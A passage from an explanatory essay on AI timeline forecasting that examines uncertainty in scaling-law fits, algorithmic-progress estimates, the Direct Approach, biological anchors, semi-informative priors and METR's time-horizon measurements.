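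*B* and β also trade off against each other when *E* is fixed. If the runs determine the data term at some typical size *D*₀, then *B*/*D*₀^β is a constant, and

$$\ln B = \text{constant} + \beta \ln D_0$$

For 20 billion tokens, ln *D*₀ is 23.7, so raising β by 0.02 (one standard error) requires *B* to rise by 61%. The pairs of β and *B* that fit lie along a curved ridge, as in the astronomers' power-law fits. Runs with more or less data only weakly limit how far one can move along the ridge, because raising β and *B* together by these amounts changes the predicted loss by less than 0.02 anywhere between 5 and 500 billion tokens.

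When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, the estimate moved far up the ridge, to β = 0.452 and *B* = 12,530, with a standard error on *B* of 61,650. The exponent *a* hardly changed, from 0.513 to 0.512, but the uncertainty in *B* and β carries over to any forecast that needs their separate values.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this difference comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best achievable fit by between 2% and 180%. Better optimisation would not remove all of it, because in a synthetic example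 two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

Those factors are so large because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If a developer divides compute optimally, both penalty terms shrink in proportion to the excess *x*, so *N* grows as *x*^(−1/α) and *D* as *x*^(−1/β). Compute is proportional to their product, so it grows as *x*^−(1/α + 1/β). The sum 1/α + 1/β is about 5.6 in the new fit and 6.5 in the original. With the new exponents, a 146-fold disagreement about compute corresponds to only a 2.4-fold disagreement about the excess. A curve's forecast of loss can therefore look accurate even when its estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss is very uncertain.

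### What a fit can and cannot know about data quality

The law counts tokens as if they were all equally useful. Suppose instead that each token is worth a fraction *q* of an ideal one, so that *D* tokens do the work of *qD*. The data term becomes

$$\frac{B}{(qD)^{\beta}} = \frac{B\,q^{-\beta}}{D^{\beta}}$$

If *q* is the same in every run, it appears only in the product *Bq*^(−β). A fit can determine this product, but no number of runs can separate poor data with a small *B* from good data with a large one. If the forecaster's prior on *q* is independent of the product, the posterior for *q* equals the prior. Like the required level, *q* is unidentified, but this does no harm when predicting the loss of a larger model on the same kind of data, because that prediction requires only the product.

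The extrapolation goes wrong when *q* changes. If developers use up the best text and their later tokens are half as useful, the data term rises by a factor of 2^β, or 29% with the new exponent. For the trillion-parameter model in the table, the excess would rise from 0.061 to 0.069, and the developer would need twice as many tokens to return to 0.061. If quality doubles, a model of the same size needs half the tokens, and therefore half the compute, to reach the same figure. A fit to one dataset cannot show which of these will happen, so the forecaster has to supply the future path of *q*, as Lifland later did with an adjustment for data bottlenecks in the AI Futures Model.

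Experimenters can learn how data quality affects loss by varying the quality themselves. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) corrupted training text to seven known degrees, at three dataset sizes, and fitted a law with the data term *B*/(*D*^β *Q*^γ). The derivation above is the special case in which γ equals β. They found that loss changed predictably with *Q*. Their experiment identifies γ for the kinds of noise they injected, but it doesn't show what *Q* will be in five years or how to measure it for text that nobody deliberately corrupted.

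In fits across models from different years, the exponent can also include improvements in data quality. If developers improved their data as they used more of it, so that *q* grew as *D*^*c*, the data term becomes proportional to 1/*D*^(β(1+*c*)). Extrapolating the fitted exponent then assumes that quality will keep rising with quantity at the old rate. This assumption is hard to spot because *c* is not a separate parameter in the fit.

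### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic efficiency has the same structure. Within one training recipe it is a constant, and *A* and *B* absorb it. Estimating its growth requires comparing recipes from different years, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects the attempts. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. They assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

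Other methods give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. It finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but describes its method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by fitting a separate trend at each level of capability and averaging the trends with subjective weights.

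Controlled experiments have given lower estimates. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, with a one-standard-deviation interval of 1.49 to 1.65. The interval is narrow because it covers only the noise in this set-up, not the uncertainty from the choice of recipes, datasets and benchmark, or the possibility that some improvements matter only in larger models.

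These differences would dominate a timeline. A millionfold gain in efficiency takes 31 years at 1.57 times a year, about 13 years at 3 times, 6 years at 10 times and a little over 3 years at 60 times. The estimates measure somewhat different things. Some, for example, include models trained on the output of larger models, which is a cheap way to catch up but doesn't help whoever is in front. A forecaster still has to decide which estimate applies to the systems in question. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and worked on the 2024 estimate, gives a personal best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and suggests that his guess could easily change.

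The cause of the gains is also disputed, which matters for extrapolation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from a small model and measured the loss of efficiency. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, but the benefit of switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer that modern language models use grew with compute. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, that switch and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains totalled a factor of 3,360, against an earlier estimate of 22,000. But their experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extrapolating to 10²³ extends the trend in the transformer's benefit by five orders of magnitude.

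Historical data can hardly separate efficiency gains that come with time from those that come with scale, because compute rose steadily throughout. Gundlach and colleagues cite a growth factor of 4.1 a year for the training compute of notable models. Suppose that measured efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year over the same period. Researchers might have been finding improvements at that rate whatever the scale, or efficiency might depend on compute alone, growing as *C*^0.78, which gives the same factor of 3. Both accounts fit the past equally well. But if compute growth slows to a factor of 2 a year, efficiency still grows by a factor of 3 on the first account and by only 1.7 on the second. If compute stops growing, efficiency also stops growing on the second account.

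A third candidate is better data. Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes the difference to training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, changing only the dataset from the 2019 version to the 2025 one gave a 12-fold gain, and changing only the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain, far less than the 44-fold product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that their innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain together, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements will therefore tend to overstate progress. If most of the improvement does come from data, much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is change in *q*, whose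 future path is unidentified.

### The Direct Approach, from loss to a date

The Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) counts AI as transformative once it can write scientific papers that an expert cannot tell from human-written ones. The calculation treats *E* as the inherent unpredictability of human text. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, a post explaining the method, notes that reaching *E* exactly would take infinite compute, so human-level performance must lie slightly above it, and the forecast depends on the size of that gap.

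Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time, applies Bayes's theorem perfectly, and wants to know whether a human or the model wrote it. If *E* really is the unpredictability of human text, each token shifts the judge's log-odds towards the right answer by an average of *L* − *E*, the excess loss. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or 2.2, so the judge needs about 2.2/(*L* − *E*) tokens. A human judge is slower by some factor φ. If the model has to survive scrutiny for *K* tokens, the excess it needs is

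$$L - E = \frac{2.2\,\varphi}{K}$$

Inverting the Chinchilla law converts this excess into an amount of compute. Projections of spending, chips and algorithms then give the year in which a developer could afford that much.

| Input | Default value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss law | Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded parameters | Fitted to training runs, with a chosen spread |
| Human slowdown φ | Median 53, with 70% between 10 and 290 | Internal poll |
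| Threshold *K* | 80% between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens | Internal poll, anchored to the length of a paper |
| Reduction because the method gives an upper bound | Shrinks the distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by 2/7, in orders of magnitude | Judged |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.4 orders of magnitude a year | Measured, in computer vision |
| Transfer of that rate to transformative models, and its ceiling | Wide distributions | Internal poll |
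| Growth in spending on training | Extension of past growth | Measured trend |
| Largest share of world output spent on one training run | 80% between 0.014% and 1.5% | Judged |
| Speed of chips | Extension of past growth | Measured trend |
| Extra gains from specialised chips | Wide distribution | Internal poll |

With the median φ and *K*, the required excess is 0.0055. Reaching it takes about 10³⁴ FLOP under the original Chinchilla fit and about 10³² under the corrected one, before the reduction for the upper bound. Even the lower figure is more than 100 million times Chinchilla's training compute, and Mlodozeniec and Frei's fits diverged at 300 times.

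Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports how changing these inputs moved the date. The interactive model's median was 2033 at the time. The default inputs changed more than once, so the median was 2036 in May 2023 and is 2029 in the table on Epoch AI's page. The last row comes from a separate Epoch AI notebook with different assumptions, so only the size of its shift is comparable.

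| Change | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% range for φ lowered from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 80% range for φ lowered to 2–5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| *K* raised tenfold | 2033 | 2057 |
| Corrected Chinchilla parameters | 2054 | 2044 |

Changes to φ and *K* in the other direction moved the median much less, because the model assumes that training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP have already failed to produce transformative AI. The correction to the scaling law, the only change in the table that came from data, brought the date forward by ten years and cut the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

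The two inputs set by judgment, φ and *K*, have so much influence because the scaling law is a power law. Raising *K* tenfold cuts the required excess to a tenth, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 400,000 with the corrected exponents and by nearly 3 million with the original ones. Epoch AI's ranges for φ and *K* correspond to standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.80 orders of magnitude. With the corrected exponents, they together give the compute requirement a standard deviation of about six orders of magnitude, whereas correcting the law moved it by about two.

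The interactive model also treats the fitted parameters as guesses. It draws α and β independently of *A* and *B*, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, and so ignores the correlation between exponents and coefficients in the fit. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.33 while *B* stays at 411 lowers the predicted loss at 20 billion tokens by 0.37, which is inconsistent with the training runs. Some of the forecast's spread therefore comes from parameter combinations that the experiments had already ruled out.

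### Does a low loss mean ability?

φ is at least measurable. Barnett and Besiroglu's report describes an experiment for it, in which human judges would try to tell real text from generated text. *K* is harder, because it depends on how much convincing text would show that a machine can do science. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that loss on internet text need not match loss on scientific papers, and that an important paper differs from all earlier ones, so that a good imitator of existing papers might still be unable to write it. The training runs behind the Chinchilla law would have come out the same whether this objection is right or wrong.

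Experiments on existing models also suggest that loss is an imperfect guide to ability. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares its models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a recipe based on NeoX scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe despite its lower loss on held-out text. The researchers suspect noise in the benchmark scores, which would itself limit how well loss can predict ability at that scale. The evidence from larger models is clearer. Anson Ho notes that gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard test of knowledge after about the same training compute.

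Forecasters may disagree with the output of a model that uses their own inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes some of the model's inputs from a forecasting tournament. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with experienced forecasters' inputs, and 65% with domain experts' inputs. When asked directly, the same groups gave 3.75% and 16%. They had forecast only some of the inputs, so the gap must come from the other inputs, the model's structure, or inconsistency in their own views. Judgement also enters when a calculated result is adjusted. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author moved the calculated distribution of the compute requirement down by "a few" orders of magnitude, because it was an upper bound, and centred a personal estimate on about 10³² FLOP.

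Most of the prior therefore enters where the Direct Approach translates loss into ability. The loss law also has serious errors when extrapolated this far, but larger training runs can reduce them, and replication has already corrected one. Loss measurements could not confirm that a model had reached the threshold, because the required excess over the floor *E* is 0.0055, less than a fifth of the standard error on *E*. A measured loss of 1.80 would be 0.11 above the floor in the original fit but below the floor in the corrected one.

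## Biological anchors and semi-informative priors: forecasts built on stated priors

The Direct Approach uses a scaling law to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. Three years earlier, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated the same quantity by comparing computers with brains. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), splits the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford that much. Past trends help answer the second question. Cotra had no trend to extend for the first, so she wrote down a prior and gave her reasons for each part of it.

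### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra takes the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, and that it would have the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing neural networks. That gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training requirement is then

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

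where *F* is the FLOP per second of experience, *P* the number of parameters, and *KP*^α the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It describes the training process, whereas METR's time horizon describes the tasks that a finished system can do. A model that learns to predict the next word may have an *H* of about a second. If a model must learn to pick up new skills as quickly as people do, Cotra thinks *H* could be months or years, because natural selection took about a generation to tell which animals learned better.

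Cotra calls *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. Lengthening *H* from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million. She therefore uses three versions of the brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons, and adds three hypotheses based on other biological quantities.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
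| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, *H* of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
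| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Biologists have measured some of the inputs to the anchors, such as the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome, but others are rough guesses. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and by 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, her figure for a nematode worm. She chose the factor of 1,000 in the lifetime anchor "somewhat arbitrarily". She thought engineers could improve on natural selection, but left the evolution anchor unadjusted, partly as "an easy fudge" in case she had underestimated evolution's computation.

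Cotra set the weights starting with the anchors that require the most compute. She thought it 90% likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80% likely that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be. She wrote that dividing the 80% among the lower-compute anchors was more "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

### From a requirement to a date

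Cotra turned the requirement into a date by projecting three trends, which Hadshar details in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Spending would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. According to Epoch AI's summary, the result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

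A simplified reconstruction shows how far the weights move the date. It treats each anchor as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the anchor's median, with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the price of compute stops falling once it is a million times lower. Algorithmic progress halves the compute each anchor requires every 2.5 years, up to a thousandfold reduction, and spending grows by 3% a year after 2040. The resulting probabilities are 9% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, close enough to Cotra's results for comparing weights.

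| Weights | Median year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2050 |
| Everything on the medium horizon | 2046 |
| Everything on the short horizon | 2035 |
| Half on the short horizon, the rest in proportion | 2040 |
| 25% on "none of these", the rest in proportion | 2059 |
| One third on the long horizon or cheaper | after 2100 |

The last two rows are not extreme. Cotra wrote that a 25% probability for "none of these" could be defensible, and that she could see how someone would put the chance of the long-horizon anchor, or something needing less compute, near one third. A reader can therefore accept all her biological estimates and trends and still get a median in the next century.

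The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that keeping only the middle anchor hardly changes the forecast, and the second row confirms this. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, but only because Cotra gave them similar weights, so the stable median doesn't show that the choice of weights is unimportant.

Changing the trends has effects of a similar size. Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement but substituted trends from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. The median moved to about 2090, mainly because the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. Unlike the weights, such forecasts can soon be checked against evidence. The superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by 2023 the most expensive run had already cost more, according to Epoch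 AI's estimates.

### How little a prior learns from waiting

Each year without transformative AI is weak evidence about the compute requirement. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the requirement is a normal distribution in log₁₀ FLOP with a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 4, a rough stand-in for Cotra's mixture. If a model is then trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and is not transformative, the forecaster can rule out all values below 27. Those values are more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and hold about 7% of the probability. Rescaling the remaining 93% moves the median from 33 to about 33.3.

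If 10³⁰ FLOP also proves too little, the median moves to 34.2, and if 10³³ does too, it moves to 35.7. The forecaster keeps expecting success a few orders of magnitude beyond the latest failure because a run is certain to fail under every requirement larger than itself, so the likelihood of its failure is flat above that point. Requirements of 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ FLOP were equally probable before the run at 10²⁷ and remain equally probable after it fails.

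Cotra made this kind of update herself. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP, and she reasoned that if that were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have built one. She excluded compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5% from each of the other four anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight.

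### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, asks in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) what we should expect if we know little more than that people have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for some time and have not succeeded. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do any mental work that people can. Davidson treats the attempt as a series of trials. In the simplest version, which Epoch AI explains with diagrams, each calendar year is one trial, and every trial has the same unknown probability of success.

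The traditional tool for this problem is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) probability of success. If each year from 1956, when a workshop gave AI its name, counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by the start of 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson finds severe problems with this calculation. One is that the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, or 99.7% if the trials were days instead of years.

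Davidson therefore uses a more general family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability, *f*. In the simplest member of the family, the chance of success at the next trial after *n* failures is

$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case *f* = 1/2. With yearly trials from 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9% if *f* is 1/100, 4.2% if it is 1/300 and 1.5% if it is 1/1,000. The historical record hardly affects these figures. With *f* at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the 4.2% to just 4.8%.

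The choice of what counts as a trial can matter much more. If each calendar year is a trial, the 16 years from 2020 contain a quarter as many trials as the 64 years before. If each researcher's year of work is a trial, and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, they contain 3.6 times as many as those 64 years. Davidson also considers trials measured in compute. A fourth input, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

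Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (Open Philanthropy, 2021) gives a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18% across other plausible inputs. For 2100, it gives 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. These ranges show how much the answer varies with the forecaster's choices. Davidson also explains that he sometimes used his judgement of a reasonable probability of AGI by a given year to constrain the inputs, adjusting each to fit the other.

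Davidson calls the estimate a prior, a starting point for someone who has not yet considered how AI works or how fast it is improving, so none of this is a flaw. But it would be a mistake to quote the 8% beside forecasts from measured trends as if both summarised evidence.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects biological estimates altogether. As Alexander paraphrases him in *Biological Anchors* (2022), such estimates always put AGI about 30 years away, and one published two years before the end of the world will do the same. Hans Moravec's predictions give this some support. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. But Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, using similar methods in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good,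 though a handful of remembered predictions is a weak test.

Yudkowsky also argued that new paradigms would make any calculation based on existing methods obsolete, just as aeroplanes became possible between 1900 and 1920 for reasons that nobody could have predicted from a trend. He thought that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Alexander judges that no such shift has occurred, because scaling has continued to work roughly as Cotra expected, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that 2050 was too late. Yudkowsky believes that mistaken timelines steered Open Philanthropy's grants, as he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

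Other critics questioned the growth inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, above all the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had spread the compute requirement over more than a dozen orders of magnitude but had entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single values. The model's uncertainty was therefore too narrow, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

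In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the criticisms he had heard of the framework but still finds it useful. He argues that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach and researchers might find a cheaper way sooner, so the date when such training becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper limit. An upper limit needs less precision than a median, but it still depends on Cotra's 90% confidence that the evolution anchor would be enough.

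Cotra soon moved to earlier dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She moved partly because AI had improved surprisingly fast, and partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which is more a change in the question than new evidence. She had also come to think that training with short horizons might be enough. In the reconstruction above, putting half the weight on the short-horizon anchor alone moves the median from 2050 to 2040.

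### When measurements replaced guesses

Alexander reports that by 2025 Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had in effect assumed 3.6-fold. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved about 3-fold a year instead of the assumed 1.3-fold. Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months (a 1.7-fold gain a year), and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI.

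The same correction affects the models that build on Cotra's. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses biological anchors to set the compute that full automation requires, then adds a feedback loop in which growth in effective compute lets AI automate more hardware and software research tasks, which makes effective compute grow faster. A second quantity set by judgment, the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them, determines how long this takes. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, sets its compute requirement in the same way. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated compute and algorithmic trends. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

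Most of the new data concerned growth, so it did little to correct the prior on the requirement. In the illustration with a median requirement of 10³³·³, a developer at 10²⁷ has 6.3 orders of magnitude to go. That takes 11 years at 3.6-fold growth and 6 years at 10.7-fold growth, so the date moves five years without any new evidence about the requirement. The new date's agreement with other recent forecasts doesn't confirm the old requirement either, since a higher requirement combined with faster growth could give the same year.

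One update also changed the compute requirement. Alexander cites a recalculation of Davidson's model by John Crox that gives 2030. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². Partial automation is better evidence about the requirement than a failed training run, because it suggests how far current systems are from full automation. But Crox had little data for the 2.5% figure and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. His recalculation also relied on Davidson's judgement that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more compute.

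Better growth data can still make the prior matter less. A standard deviation of four orders of magnitude in the requirement spreads the forecast date by about seven years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and by about four years at 10.7-fold. The prior matters less only while growth stays fast, and spending cannot outpace the economy forever. In the reconstruction of Cotra's model, effective compute takes seven or eight years to grow tenfold once algorithms and spending have slowed in the 2040s. If the requirement lies beyond what developers can reach before such a slowdown, each extra order of magnitude in the prior again adds most of a decade. The AI Futures Project has since dropped the comparison with brains and sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

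## METR's time horizons: errors in the measurement

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to about a thousand passes and failures. The result depends on which tasks METR chose, its estimates of how long they take people, and the shape of the curve. A mistake in any of these could shift a forecast by a few months or distort the growth rate that the forecast extends.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

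METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR estimates a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

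METR assumes that an AI's chance of success on a task of human length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds the *h* and β that make the AI's observed results most probable, separately for each AI. Each task in a family of *n* has a weight of 1/√*n*, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

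Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is 11 hours 59 minutes and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of *h*, or 70 minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that an AI can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on tasks it usually fails, because that flattens the curve.

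To calculate its error bars, METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Extra attempts at the same task add little information, so the number of different tasks limits the precision. Nguyen and Fithian expect that if attempts were independent, an AI would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%.

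### What a wrong horizon costs in months

In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tested how far the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. To convert his results into dates, suppose that every horizon in the trend is too high by a factor *k*. Correcting them lowers the whole line by log₂ *k* doublings without changing its slope, so the forecast moves later by

months of delay = 4.3 × log₂ *k*

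The delay is the same whether the required level is a month or a century. The table applies this formula to Barry's figures for recent AIs.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4.3 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.7 months later |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 2.2 months later, possibly 0 to 5.7 |
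| Leaving out public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3.2 months later |
| A mistake in the fit, since corrected | Up to 20% lower | Up to 1.4 months later |

Even large errors change a forecast date little if they are constant. With the public tasks removed and a correction for noise, Barry's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure, but this delays the forecast date by only five months.

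METR excludes people who failed a task when it calculates the task's length, although a failure after several hours suggests that the task is long. ErnestScribbler found that counting these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which brings the forecast date forward by about two months. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the date would move by about five months.

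The type of work makes a bigger difference. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At the same pace, that gap equals 23 to 29 months of progress. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, so forecasts for those kinds of work may be off by a roughly constant amount of time.

### The AI at the end of the suite

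Most of the errors in the table are largest for the most capable AI, which was Opus 4.6 when Barry wrote. For an AI with a horizon of ten minutes, there are many shorter and many longer tasks, and those tasks show where its success rate falls to half. Few tasks were longer than Opus 4.6's horizon and none were longer than 30 hours, so its estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

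The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail these. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, three times as much as a failure where the curve predicts 90%. The fit can reduce this penalty by making the whole curve shallower. For an AI that passes most of the suite, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

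Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into passes. This improved its record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. He also tried fitting a single β for all AIs. This version predicted results on held-out task families better than any of the alternatives, and it implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6.

Errors in task length also matter most at this end. About 80% of single human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. METR is therefore more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizon of any AI that passes them. To estimate the effect, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extended that relationship back to zero noise.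 This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but the method is rough, since adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. Removing the 34 public tasks changed most AIs' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public problems in AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

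*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, that range spans 16 months of progress.

### Eighty per cent of which tasks?

A forecaster who cares about reliability might use 80% horizons, but these depend much more on the statistical model. Moss fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts on tasks drawn at random.

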